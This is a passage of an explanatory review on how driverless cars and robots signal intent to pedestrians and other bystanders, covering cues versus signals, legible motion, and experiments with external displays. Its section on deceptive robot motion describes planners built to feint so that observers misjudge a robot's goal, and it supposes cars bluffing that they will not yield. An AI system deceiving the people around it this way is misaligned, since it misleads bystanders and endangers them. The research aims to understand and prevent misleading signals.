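# How autonomous machines signal to people, and how those signals mislead

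## What a machine can tell the people around it

Driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and other autonomous machines share streets and buildings with people who need to predict what the machines will do next. People judge this from how a machine moves, how it looks, and any lights, text or sounds its makers have added. They sometimes judge wrongly, and may then step into the machine's path. For example, a pedestrian may be waiting at a kerb with no traffic light when a driverless car approaches in the near lane and slows down. The pedestrian has a few seconds to decide whether the car is stopping for them, without a driver's face or hand signals to go by.

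### Cues and signals

A car that slows near a pedestrian may be letting them cross, or it may be slowing for a queue further on, in which case the pedestrian learns something from a movement that had nothing to do with them. Biologists who study animal communication describe this difference as one between signals and cues. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* slightly modifies the usual definition of a signal, by John Maynard Smith and David Harper: a signal is an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of those effects, and that works because the response to it also evolved. A push also makes another animal move, but selection did not shape the push for that purpose. A cue informs others without having evolved to do so. For example, a wolf learns from a deer's limp that the deer will be easy prey, though the limp does not benefit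 the deer.

Mach
ine signals are the product of design rather than natural selection. A signal is a feature or action of a machine designed to inform people, such as a turn indicator. People can also learn from a cue, such as a car slowing for traffic ahead, though informing them is not its purpose.

Cues can become signals through a process biologists call ritualization. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* describes a case among agents that forage from a nest. At first, an agent's return time and the length of its stay in the nest informed the others only incidentally. Selection then turned both into signals of where food lay. Engineers can also deliberately turn braking from a cue into a signal. The 2019 paper *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality* investigates how to "hack" a vehicle's motion to convey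 the vehicle's intent to a pedestrian.

In *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025) describe a car's approach to a pedestrian at the kerb by the time gap, which is the car's distance from the pedestrian divided by its speed, and by how quickly that gap changes. At a steady speed the gap shrinks by one second every second. If the car brakes evenly to stop right at the pedestrian, the gap still shrinks by half a second every second until the car stops. Braking this way is safe but communicates poorly, because a pedestrian who already found the gap too short sees it getting shorter. In their model, which takes its numbers from earlier studies of crossing, a pedestrian judging by the car's change of speed alone has an even chance of accepting the gap only once it is growing by half a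 second every second. By their formula, this means braking about three times as hard as the even stop would require from the same distance and speed. Their software therefore tries many possible trajectories, estimates how likely the pedestrian is to cross in response to each, and weighs that against time, comfort and energy. They have shown this in simulation, with modelled pedestrians, so it remains a calculation about what people would accept.

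Traffic researchers use slightly different categories. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, call a behaviour implicit communication if it changes the road user's own movement or perception and others can also read it as a message. Explicit communication, such as a horn or a hand gesture, does not change the road user's own movement or perception. Neither definition requires an intent to inform, so implicit communication covers both a car that slows for a queue and a car whose software slows it early so that a pedestrian will notice. The narrower biological terms, cue and signal, are more useful for studying misleading machines because they distinguish misreadings of a message that a designer chose from misreadings of behaviour that no designer chose as a message.

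### Six things a machine may convey

A pedestrian must recognise a signal as a signal and also know what it is about. The headlamp flash is the standard cautionary example. In earlier studies that Markkula and colleagues reviewed, drivers flashed their headlamps to let someone else go first, to announce that they were going first, and to press a slower car ahead to move. Machines can convey at least six kinds of content, and a person who mistakes one kind for another forms a false belief even when the machine is working perfectly.

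A status signal shows what state a machine is in, and an intent signal shows what it is about to do. A cleaning robot, for example, might have a lamp for "charging" and an arrow for the side to which it is about to turn. *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment with a simulated car that has both kinds of signal. (An eHMI, or external human-machine interface, is a display on the outside of a vehicle.) A light on the windscreen around the mirror shows that the car is automated, as do the blue-green marker lamps devised for real cars. A separate band of light around the body pulses when the car intends to yield. The mirror light stays on whether or not the car is going to stop, so a pedestrian who mistakes it for the yielding light can be misled even though the display is correct.

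Spoken messages can convey both a machine's status and its intent. The driverless-taxi company Waymo (2023) introduced external audio alerts for stopped cars. An alert may tell pedestrians that the company is working to get the car moving, which is status, or that they are standing in the car's planned path, which is intent.

Signals of perception show what the machine has detected. People can easily get this information from a driver, who has to turn their head or eyes to look at a pedestrian. An automated vehicle's sensors typically do not turn visibly towards what they are sensing, according to Markkula and colleagues, so designers have to add something that conveys this information. One option is a pair of "I see you" eyes, which the U.S. Department of Transportation lists among six prototype displays that researchers showed to 30 participants as video overlays. Another is a yellow pedestrian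 symbol on Waymo's roof display, which indicates that a person is crossing the road, according to TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*. *Robot Betrayal*, by the philosopher John Danaher, discusses a misleading case, in which a social robot's eyes turn away from a person while a concealed camera keeps recording them.

What a machine has seen is different from what it can see or do. Eyes painted on a robot suggest an ability, permanently and to everyone who passes, though Danaher remarks that they should not convince anyone that the robot can see. The nearest example among vehicles is a car that shows how confident it is. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) compared cars that showed their confidence on an explicit display with cars that conveyed it through how they braked. Participants consistently understood the display. They found the braking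 harder to interpret when confidence was low, probably because the car then slowed irregularly.

People also want to know what a machine is for, including whom it serves. Waymo (2022) displays a customisable "Car ID" on the roof or dashboard of each rider's assigned car so that the rider can pick it out at the roadside. To a passer-by, the same display is at most a hint that the car has come for somebody. A hospital pharmacy's name on the side of a courier robot also indicates whom the robot serves, and a police force's colours on a patrol robot would suggest that it serves the police, whether or not they run it.

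Finally, a machine can give people instructions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's list includes a car that shows the WALK and DON'T WALK symbols of a pedestrian crossing, and a delivery robot may play a recorded request to stand clear. Instructions require more information than the other kinds of content. A car can signal that it is yielding based only on its own plan, but WALK is good advice only if the rest of the street is safe too. Colley and colleagues chose their pulsing band partly because it can show an intention to yield without looking like an instruction or advice.

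### Why a light and a braking car differ in reliability

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. A costly signal is one that would be expensive to send if it were false. A light that signals a car is yielding is close to cheap talk, because the same small current lights it whether or not the car is going to stop, and software can switch it off at once.

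Braking delays the car and makes the ride somewhat less comfortable, and it also changes what the car can do next. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, but less than 3 from 20. If it has slowed to 20 and its software then abandons the plan to yield, it needs about four seconds to get back to 50 at an ordinary acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and the pedestrian can see it speeding up during that time. Braking commits the car only partly to yielding, since it can still pull away. But a pedestrian who wrongly relies on the braking is in far less danger than one who wrongly relies on a light on a car at full speed.

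Signals that are easy to fake can still be useful when both sides want the same outcome, because the sender has little reason to mislead. Pedestrians and a car's operator both want to avoid a collision, but their interests conflict over who goes first. *Hacking Nonverbal Communication* notes that always yielding may stop being practical as automated cars become more common, and cites evidence that traffic flows better when cars can communicate that they will not yield. An operator could then gain by having its cars signal that they will not stop, even if their software would always make them stop, because pedestrians would wait.

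An honest signal also doesn't have to put its sender at much of a disadvantage. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) describes how a trait that already varies with an animal's quality becomes a signal of that quality. If high-quality animals would grow a much larger trait anyway, a low-quality animal has to depart far from its own best size to imitate them, so honest signals can carry almost no disadvantage. If the trait varies only slightly with quality, imitation is easy, and the better animals have to exaggerate the trait to stand out. Cars offer a loose parallel. On a fast road, a car that is going to yield drives very differently from one that isn't, and people can tell them apart by ordinary braking. In a slow queue, both cars are creeping, so the yielding car would have to do something more marked.

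A signal's reliability therefore depends on how hard it would be to fake, and designers can make even a cheap light hard to fake. A brake lamp costs almost nothing to run, yet people can rely on it because it is tied to the brakes. A yielding light that worked only while the car was really slowing would gain some of the same reliability.

A car's movement can be reliable evidence and still be vague. Colley and colleagues observe that a slowing car may be yielding, approaching with caution or uncertain what to do. A light can show which of the three applies, which is the main reason for adding one, but it is much easier to get wrong than the movement.

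### Three ways for a signal to fail

The most obvious failure is a false signal. A car turns on its yielding light but then drives through because of a fault or because its software has changed the plan. A missing signal can also mislead. Amann and colleagues cite an argument that people may take an unlit display to mean the car will not yield, so if the lamp fails on a car that is about to stop, they may think it will keep going.

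In other cases the signal is true and people infer too much from it. Colley and colleagues built a virtual two-lane street where an automated car in the near lane stops for the pedestrian, but human-driven cars in the far lane do not. The automated car's yielding light correctly indicates that this car is letting the pedestrian go, but a pedestrian who takes it to mean that the road is clear is in danger. Over-reliance is acting on a signal more than its accuracy or meaning warrants. A misleading signal is one that tends to give a reasonable observer a false belief, whether or not anyone intended that.

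A deceptive signal is a misleading signal that somebody designed or chose in order to produce the false belief. The car that bluffs by displaying a refusal to stop would be one. A signal can also deceive without stating anything false. The eyes of Danaher's robot really do point elsewhere, but people draw a false conclusion from that. This is a working definition, and some authors do not require intention.

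A pedestrian who has nearly been hit cannot tell whether the lamp was broken, whether they read too much into it, or whether someone set it up to mislead them. These failures need different remedies. A better sensor, for example, does not help a pedestrian who takes one car's lamp to mean that a driver in the far lane will also stop.

### Drivers, users and bystanders

How much the pedestrian can infer also depends on who, if anyone, is driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and the most important boundary here is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, driver assistance may steer and control the speed together, but a person is still driving and must watch the road. From level 3 up, an automated driving system does all the driving while it is engaged, and nobody has to watch the road. At level 3, a person must still be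 ready to take over when the system requests it. At levels 4 and 5, according to Colley and colleagues, no human operator needs to be present.

People outside the car can't easily see whether it is operating at level 2 or level 3. Someone in the driving seat looking down at a phone is neglecting their job at level 2 but may be doing nothing wrong at level 3. Eye contact also changes its meaning, because a friendly look from someone who isn't driving doesn't mean the car will stop.

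A Waymo rider has an app, sets their own Car ID and knows what it means when it lights up on the roof. A bystander, meaning a person near the machine who is neither its user nor its operator, doesn't get this help. On some Waymo cars, the same roof display shows pedestrians a pattern of shifting grey and white rectangles, which TechSpot explains as the intention to yield. The pattern doesn't convey that to someone who hasn't read the explanation. Waymo acknowledges that sharing the road with driverless cars is new to many people.

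Bystanders are therefore especially hard to design signals for. They did not choose the machine, and nobody has trained them or given them a manual. They include children, who may not interpret external displays correctly, as Colley and colleagues warn, and people with impaired vision, who preferred clear speech in an earlier study. Several bystanders may be looking at once, so a cyclist may also see a light meant for a pedestrian, even though the car will not stop for the cyclist. A regular rider who misreads a symbol can learn its meaning on later trips, but a pedestrian may be meeting that make of car for the first time and have only a few seconds to work out what its lights mean.

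## Reading intent from movement

A pedestrian who can't interpret an unfamiliar light can still watch how the machine moves. People read each other the same way. When someone reaches across a table, others can often tell which cup they want before the hand gets there. Roboticists have modeled this guess mathematically, and a robot can use the model to make its goal clear or to hide it. They developed the model for robots that reach for objects, but the same reasoning helps explain how people read an approaching car.

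### Legible and predictable movement

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued that a robot can move the way people expect without making its intentions obvious, because legibility and predictability are separate properties that can conflict. A movement is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the correct goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

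Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual quick hand, as anyone who knows them would expect. They write more carefully when somebody else has to read the note.

If there is only one bottle on a table, a robot that reaches straight for it is both predictable and legible. With two bottles side by side, the first part of a straight reach towards one could also be the start of a reach towards the other. If the robot swings its hand outwards, away from the other bottle, an observer will know sooner which one it is reaching for. The swing is less predictable, though, because someone who already knew the goal would expect a straight reach.

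### A model of the observer's guess

The model assumes that observers expect a robot to be efficient. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and the observer treats a path as exponentially less probable the more it costs. Suppose the robot has travelled part of the way, from its start to some point Q. The observer's probability for a goal G is then

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(cost so far + cheapest cost from Q to G)) / exp(−(cheapest cost from start to G))

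P(G) is the prior, or how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The top of the fraction depends on the cost of the path so far plus the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G. The bottom depends on the lowest possible cost of getting from the start to G. The fraction therefore lowers a goal's probability if the path so far would be a wasteful way of reaching it. Dividing each result by the sum over all the goals turns the results into probabilities.

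A small example shows the conflict between the two properties. It treats shorter paths as better. Dragan and Srinivasa's own examples instead minimize the square of the speed, added up over the movement, which also makes a straight line the best path when nothing is in the way. A robot starts at (0, 0) and must reach the object at (−1, 3). A second object stands at (1, 3), and the observer initially thinks both are equally likely to be the target. Each object is about 3.16 units from the start.

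If the robot moves one unit straight towards the left object, it is then 2.16 units from that object and 2.44 from the right one. The difference is about 0.28, so the probability that it is heading for the left object is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.28)), or 57%. The robot has covered nearly a third of the distance, but the observer can still do only slightly better than guess. If the robot moves one unit to (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the distances are 2.41 and 3.00, and the probability rises to 64%. The table compares these moves with two others, assuming that the robot goes straight to the left object afterwards.

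| First move, one unit long | Probability of the left object | Total path |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the left object | 57% | 3.16 |
| Out to the left, to (−0.8, 0.6) | 64% | 3.41 (8% longer) |
| Up the middle, to (0, 1) | 50% | 3.24 (2% longer) |
| Out to the right, to (0.8, 0.6) | 36% | 4.00 (26% longer) |

Only the comparison between the moves is meaningful, because the percentages themselves depend on the unit of length. A smaller unit makes every cost larger and the observer more certain.

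To plan a legible movement, Dragan and Srinivasa's software averages the probability of the true goal over the whole path, giving more weight to the early part. It starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the average. This produces the kind of exaggeration animators have long used to make movements readable, although nobody programmed it in. The closer together the objects are, the more the robot has to exaggerate. With three objects in a row, the best path to the middle one is straight, since leaning to either side would suggest a neighbour.

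Legibility can also conflict with other things people want from a robot. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the planner sends the robot closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because passing on that side makes it clearer which of the two goals the robot is heading for. In some layouts, the legibility score keeps rising however strange the path becomes. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the path's cost, because they expect people who see very strange behaviour to stop reasoning as the model assumes.

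### Experiments on legible movement

In an online test of the model, 432 people watched videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human actor, each heading for one of two objects either directly or with an exaggerated swing. The actor's head was cropped out so that viewers couldn't follow the actor's gaze.

Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earned more points the earlier they answered correctly. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with an expected 2.5 for guessing at random moments. Other participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated on a seven-point scale how well the movement matched their drawing. They rated the direct path 0.8 points higher on average.

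Both results went the way the model predicts, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in each. When HERB moved, the direct path was no more predictable than the swing. Dragan and Srinivasa report the expected result for the human actor, but the printed p-value of 0.28 wouldn't support it and may be a misprint.

A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, varied how far the dot could exaggerate its path. Moderate exaggeration made the goal much clearer than a straight path did, and this time the amount of exaggeration explained about 20% of the variation in scores. Exaggerating further brought no additional gain. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected extreme exaggeration to do worse, but most people who saw it answered in the first few moments, before the path became very odd.

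They therefore showed 90 more people the whole first half of the movement. People were more often right, and more confident, when the movement was moderately exaggerated than when it was exaggerated a lot or not at all. With the most extreme path, people were more inclined to believe the robot was going for neither object.

*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also tested such movements in a physical task that people carried out together with a robot. The results suggest that legible and predictable movement improved performance and made the work more fluent, and that people trusted the robot more and felt more comfortable. People in such a task know which objects the robot might reach for, but someone who meets a delivery robot on a pavement may not know its possible goals. The model is of little use without that knowledge.

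### Movement that hides the goal

The last row of the table shows deceptive motion, which *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) defines as motion that tricks the observer into believing that the robot isn't moving towards its actual goal. The paper's planner uses the same model of the observer but lowers the probability of the true goal. In the example, hiding the goal is far less efficient than making it clear, because the robot has to come back from the wrong side. *Acting deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) describes an algorithm for the separate decision of whether a robot should deceive at all.

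They began by asking six untrained people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot. In 67% of cases, the untrained participants exaggerated the movement towards the wrong object. Less often, they alternated between the two objects or kept the dot between them for as long as possible.

The next experiment showed 234 people a video that stopped at one of three points along a path. The planner's path, the animator's and one by an untrained participant all misled more people than a straight path did. Towards the end of the planner's path, 65% of viewers identified the true goal. The untrained participant's path misled people for longer, because the dot hovered around the wrong object before darting to the right one. In a further comparison involving 313 people, exaggeration misled more of them than going up the middle or alternating did. The planner also worked on a real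 robot arm, in videos that 120 people watched.

Dragan and colleagues tested how people feel about such a trick by having 12 people play a game against the robot. Each player had to guess which of two bottles the robot was reaching for and grab that bottle first. The robot played two rounds without feinting, then feinted. Seven players thought it had deceived them on purpose. Two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for instance because it needed to stretch out. Afterwards, players rated the robot as a better opponent but trusted it less. One player trusted it as much as before because, he argued, it had broken no rules. Twelve people are too few to show how common these reactions are.

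Still, the game shows that someone can mistake a deliberate feint for a movement the robot had to make. People can also make the opposite mistake. An arm that swings wide to avoid a lamp may look as if it is reaching for something else, which is misleading but not deceptive. Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot with this kind of model could also detect when it is about to mislead people by accident.

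The last experiment repeated the deception over six rounds with 51 people. The exaggerated feint fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer by the sixth, as they learned to bet on the other object. Across all six rounds, a robot that mixed honest movements with feints fooled people most often. Regular users of a machine could learn to recognize its feints in the same way, but a bystander who meets it only once has no chance to.

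### Do people expect efficient movement?

All of this assumes that observers expect efficient movement, and the evidence supports that assumption well for simple shapes. Every participant in the first deception study drew a straight line when asked to draw how a dot would normally travel to its goal. Some of those the robot arm deceived reasoned as the model assumes, saying that its first movement would have been inefficient if its goal had been the other bottle.

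HERB is a harder case because some people expected it to reach in a straight line, while others drew something closer to the exaggerated swing. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people to explain what they expected, and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other bottle unless it came from the side. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. They may all have expected HERB to be efficient, but they disagreed about what would be efficient for a body like that.

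The model also overestimates how unsure people are. When the dot went up the middle, the model's probabilities were close to 50:50, yet many viewers were very confident that it was "clearly" heading for one side. A robot could try to learn what a particular observer expects, or people could get used to the way it moves. Dragan and Srinivasa found that familiarity helped with fairly natural movements but had severe limits. Neither is much use to a passer-by. Cars have an advantage because nearly everyone already knows roughly how a car moves when it is about to stop.

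### How road users read each other

A pedestrian waiting to cross has fewer possibilities to consider than someone watching a robot at a table, because the car will either let them go first or keep going. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) studied how pedestrians and ordinary drivers settle who goes first. They observed 701 encounters at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens where pedestrians crossed without traffic lights. Observers used an app to record where people looked, how they moved, and any gestures or signals.

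At all the sites, drivers rarely honked or flashed their headlights, and neither drivers nor pedestrians gestured much. Pedestrians who filled in a questionnaire after crossing were more likely to report going by the vehicle's behaviour than by anything the driver did. This fits badly with official advice in places such as California and Arizona, where the authorities have told pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers. Lee and colleagues review earlier studies, which conflict on whether eye contact matters. Some found that pedestrians may not notice the driver at all.

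Rare signals can still be important, because people may save them for encounters that movement hasn't settled. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer review 15 recent papers and conclude that encounters tend to start with movement, while explicit signals become more frequent as road users get closer. An automated car that relied on movement alone might therefore handle most encounters well but struggle with the few in which a driver would have waved.

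People also use the setting to judge intent. In a study by Felbel and colleagues (2025), drivers on a German motorway talked through their lane changes. Other vehicles' movements made up 42% of the communication they described, context such as the spacing between vehicles made up 45%, and explicit signals such as indicators made up only 13%. In the model, context supplies the prior. A pedestrian at a zebra crossing already expects cars to stop, so slight braking is enough to confirm that a car is stopping. The same braking mid-block may leave them unsure.

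### When a car brakes and how hard

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can stop at a crossing 50 metres away by braking evenly at about 1.9 metres per second squared, which takes about seven seconds. If it instead waits and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it continues at full speed for nearly two seconds. During that time it moves exactly like a car that isn't going to stop, so the pedestrian can rely only on prior expectations about whether it will.

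Braking at 4 metres per second squared straight away has the opposite effect. After two seconds the car has slowed to about 21 kilometres an hour, compared with 36 under even braking, and still has 30 metres to go. A car that was going to drive through would not need to slow down so much so early, unless something else was in its way. Braking early and hard is the counterpart of the robot's exaggerated swing. The earlier the car brakes, the sooner the pedestrian starts to get evidence that it will stop, and harder braking makes that evidence build up faster.

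The exaggeration takes extra time here too. If the car then has to roll gently up to the crossing and stop, the whole manoeuvre takes about 12 seconds. But if the pedestrian understands early and crosses, the car may not have to stop at all. The planning software by Amann and colleagues makes this trade-off each time the car approaches a crossing, so it is in effect a legibility planner for cars.

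Experiments with people suggest that pedestrians respond to the timing and strength of braking in combination. Yang and colleagues (2024) linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator so a real driver and pedestrian could meet in the same virtual street. According to Lee and Domeyer, drivers made their decision either early or late, and pedestrians crossed more deliberately after some combinations of braking time and strength than after others. Drivers also steered towards the pedestrian when they were yielding and away when they weren't.

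A movement also has to be big enough to notice. Mohammad and colleagues (2024) had automated cars in a driving simulator slow down briefly to signal their intention to drivers who wanted to overtake. These "nudges" had no effect on which gaps the drivers accepted or how fast they responded, perhaps because the drivers couldn't perceive them in the simulator. If a car brakes very gently for its passengers' comfort, people outside may not notice the signal.

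How much a car's motion could tell a perfect observer is a different matter. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, calculate the acceleration that one party would need in order to reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the other:

a = 2(d − vT) / T²

Here d is that party's distance from the point, v is its speed, and T is the time the other party will take to get there. Suppose a pedestrian is two seconds from the point and a car is 40 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second. To arrive at the same time, the car would have to accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, which an ordinary car can't do, so the pedestrian can go first. If the car is 25 metres away and travelling at 14 metres per second, the required acceleration is −1.5 metres per second squared. The car would arrive slightly before the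 pedestrian unless it slowed down a little, so either could go first. Visible braking is most useful in cases like this.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the two parts of this formula, using 275 encounters that drones had filmed at junctions without traffic lights. It predicted who would go first with about 95% accuracy. Yet they also hold that movement alone communicates little to pedestrians, and they use the classifier to decide when a car should turn on a display as well. Both can be true, because the classifier was given measured speeds and distances, which a pedestrian has to estimate by eye. It also judged many moments from each encounter, and the later ones were probably easy to classify.

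### Cars that seem to have no driver

People might read the same braking differently if the driver's seat looked empty. Researchers can test this by hiding the driver, so an ordinary car appears to drive itself. Lee and Domeyer credit this approach to the Ghost Driver study by Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016). Because a person is still driving, the car can brake just as it would with a visible driver, and any change in people's behaviour must come from what they see or believe.

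Harkin and colleagues (2025) used a hidden driver in a car that turned at a German junction with traffic lights. Pedestrians and cyclists started crossing sooner in front of this car than in front of conventional ones, and turned to look at it more often during and after crossing, but did not report feeling less safe. Only 18.7% identified the car as automated. In a similar study in the Netherlands by Berge and colleagues (2025), 30% of cyclists noticed on their own that there was no driver, and 98% noticed once prompted.

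Someone who hasn't noticed the empty seat is reacting to what seems an ordinary car. Such studies therefore support the view that movement matters most, but they are weaker evidence of how people treat a car they know to be driverless. Mohammad and colleagues observe that studies tended to find a difference in behaviour when participants were told about the automation beforehand, and often found none when they weren't.

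The low figures also mean that many bystanders may wrongly believe somebody is at the wheel. This does little harm while the car moves as a careful driver would. It could matter when the car does something unexpected, since a pedestrian may then look for a driver's wave or count on a driver to notice them. Using a hidden human driver to stand in for software may also make the car easier to read, because people already know how human drivers brake. An automated car that slows down earlier, later or less smoothly would be harder for them to read.

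## Lights, text and sounds that announce what a machine will do

An automated car can also announce its next move with a light, a written message or a sound. Dey and colleagues had counted 70 designs for such signals by mid-2019. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) analysed 620 publications on the subject from 2014 to 2025 and found broad agreement that a display should use a simple visual cue to make the car's intention clear. Researchers still disagree about how to build such displays and whether cars need them.

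### Medium, placement and timing

Most designers choose a light or a screen. Tran and colleagues counted 163 publications on lights and 153 on screens or panels, compared with 47 on eyes and faces, 44 on sounds and 37 on images projected onto the road. A band of light doesn't depend on language, but people have to learn what its pulsing means. *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) reviews the arguments for and against displays and cites studies in which people mistook such lights for sensors.

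People who know the language can understand text without training, but they have to be close enough to read it and focus on it. A symbol works in any language, though an arrow could mean either that the car is going that way or that the pedestrian should. A sound reaches people who aren't looking, but also everyone else in earshot. A projection can mark a specific piece of road, usually the car's path or an imitation zebra crossing.

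A display on the front bumper is of little use to a cyclist riding beside the car, so Colley and colleagues ran their light band around all four sides. But more people then see a message that may not be meant for them.

Some participants in Colley and colleagues' study complained that the light came on too late. The researchers concluded that a light that starts only once the car has stopped just confirms what people can already see. They recommend signalling three to five seconds before the car would arrive, which at 50 kilometres an hour means 42 to 69 metres away. An earlier signal gives pedestrians more time to use it, but it also leaves more time for the car's plan to change, and pedestrians can't confirm the signal from the car's movement until the car brakes.

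### "WALK" and "STOPPING"

A car that is about to stop could show a pedestrian "WALK", which is an instruction written from the pedestrian's point of view. It could instead show "STOPPING", which describes the car's action from the car's point of view and leaves the pedestrian to decide what to do.

People can't always tell whether a display refers to the car or to the pedestrian. De Winter and Dodou list several that caused this confusion, including the word "GO", arrows and a red lamp. "GO" could mean that the pedestrian should go or that the car is about to. A red lamp could mean that the pedestrian should stop or that the car is stopping, and someone who picks the wrong meaning will do the opposite of what the designer wanted. A frown on the front of a car is ambiguous in the same way, because it could be about the car's plans or the pedestrian's.

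"STOPPING" is correct as long as the car stops, but whether "WALK" is correct also depends on other traffic, such as a vehicle in the next lane or a cyclist about to pass on the inside. The car's sensors may detect some of this traffic, but a van can block their view of the far lane, and the car can't control other drivers. According to de Winter and Dodou, human-factors experts and existing guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) therefore advise against giving pedestrians instructions.

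There is a reasonable case for letting cars instruct pedestrians. Pedestrian traffic lights already do so, and de Winter and Dodou note that an instruction from a car would be just as unambiguous, and safe if the car could establish that the road was clear. But a single car can't hold back other vehicles, as a traffic light does by showing red to the traffic that would otherwise cross the pedestrian's path.

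People understand instructions fastest in comprehension tests, but instructions also make the strongest claims, so designers have a difficult choice. The test results don't show that people would respond as quickly to "STOPPING", because they would still have to work out what to do.

### Who the message is for

Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian on the near pavement and lights up the word "WALK". A second pedestrian is waiting on the opposite side, where traffic is still moving. A cyclist is coming up behind the car, and an oncoming driver is waiting to turn across its path. All three may see the display, and any of them could take it as permission to go.

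"STOPPING" works better here because it is true for everyone who reads it, but the oncoming driver may still conclude that the car is stopping to let them turn, and pull out just as the pedestrian steps off the kerb. A light that means "I am yielding" is worse, because a car always yields to somebody in particular and the light doesn't show to whom.

People misunderstand displays or respond late partly because they are unsure whom the message is for, according to *TransCAVE-E* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026). De Winter and Dodou suggest that designers could send a message to one person through augmented-reality glasses or a phone, but that would help only bystanders who had the device with them. The problem gets harder when two or more cars signal to the same pedestrian. In 2022, de Winter and Dodou thought researchers had not yet considered this situation. Tran and colleagues have since counted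 43 publications on encounters with several pedestrians or vehicles, and 13 on directing a message at a particular road user.

Some messages are useful only to people other than the pedestrian. In an example from the ISO guidance, a car approaching a crossing shows the driver behind it that people are on the road ahead. The yellow pedestrian on Waymo's roof display conveys much the same thing. It helps a driver who can't see past the Waymo car, but somebody on the pavement might take it as an invitation to cross.

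### What displays achieve in experiments

De Winter and Dodou base much of their case for displays on a virtual-reality experiment with 28 participants, which de Winter helped to run. Each participant stood at the kerb of a two-lane street and held down a button while they felt safe to cross. Cars came towards them at 50 kilometres an hour. Most drove straight past, but about one in seven or eight started braking 35 metres away and stopped just short of the participant.

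Some cars had no display. The others had lamps on the front that worked like brake lights, a bar of light that swept from side to side, a smiling face or the word "WALK". The display changed when the car was 50, 35 or 20 metres away, which was before, as or after the car began to brake. The cars came in three sizes, from a tiny Smart to a Ford pickup truck.

When a yielding car had no display, participants felt safe for 65% of the time it spent approaching and standing still. With a display, this rose to between 74% and 76%, depending on the type. Most of the gain came during the approach. When the car was 20 metres away, at most 5 of the 28 participants felt safe if it had no display, compared with between 11 and 20 if a display had changed at 50 or 35 metres. When the display changed made more difference than which type it was, and the size of a yielding car hardly mattered.

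Participants responded to the text the first time they saw it, but needed several encounters to learn what the lights and the face meant. Afterwards they looked at pictures of the displays signalling that the vehicle was yielding. Of the 28 participants, 27 said they would feel safe crossing in front of a vehicle showing the text, compared with 22 for the smile, 18 for the front brake lights and 17 for the sweeping bar. Twenty-three ranked having no display last among the five options.

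De Winter and Dodou describe the early displays as a route to "superhuman performance", because a human driver has no good way to announce a stop before starting to brake. They add that the displays made people feel less safe in front of cars that were not going to stop, but the experiment found no reliable difference. Participants felt safe 19% of the time when such a car had no display and 17% to 20% of the time when it had one. The displays helped people cross sooner when it was safe, but didn't make them more likely to hold back when it wasn't. Participants also pressed a button instead of stepping into the road, and no display announced a stop that didn't happen.

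Colley and colleagues tested whether one design could serve different kinds of road user. Each of their 40 participants acted as a pedestrian, a driver and a cyclist, with and without the pulsing light band. As drivers, they came to a junction where every car was waiting for another to go. As cyclists, they had to ride straight on while automated cars turned right across their path. In some runs, other people stood nearby or crossed in front of them.

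Participants in all three roles gave better ratings when the cars had the light band. On a scale from −3 to +3, their sense of safety averaged 1.62 with the band and 0.64 without it, and they found the task less mentally demanding with it. Their behaviour changed less. With the band, drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner, cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer, and pedestrians showed no reliable difference. Cyclists also mostly looked at the automated cars more when the band was there, so it may have made them feel better while giving them one more thing to check.

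Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design can work for everyone. They describe the light as unexplained, but before each run with the display, participants read that the strip would blink as soon as the car intended to let them cross. The results therefore can't show that an unprepared passer-by would understand it. The relevant car also always yielded to the participant. The study therefore shows that people in each role can use a message meant for them, but not what a cyclist will do on seeing a message meant for a pedestrian.

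Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the number of messages by showing one only when the car and the pedestrian seem to be at odds. Their software gives each of them a value between 0 and 1, where a higher value means a stronger tendency to go first. It then combines the car's value, c, with the pedestrian's value, p:

agreement = c(1 − p) + p(1 − c)

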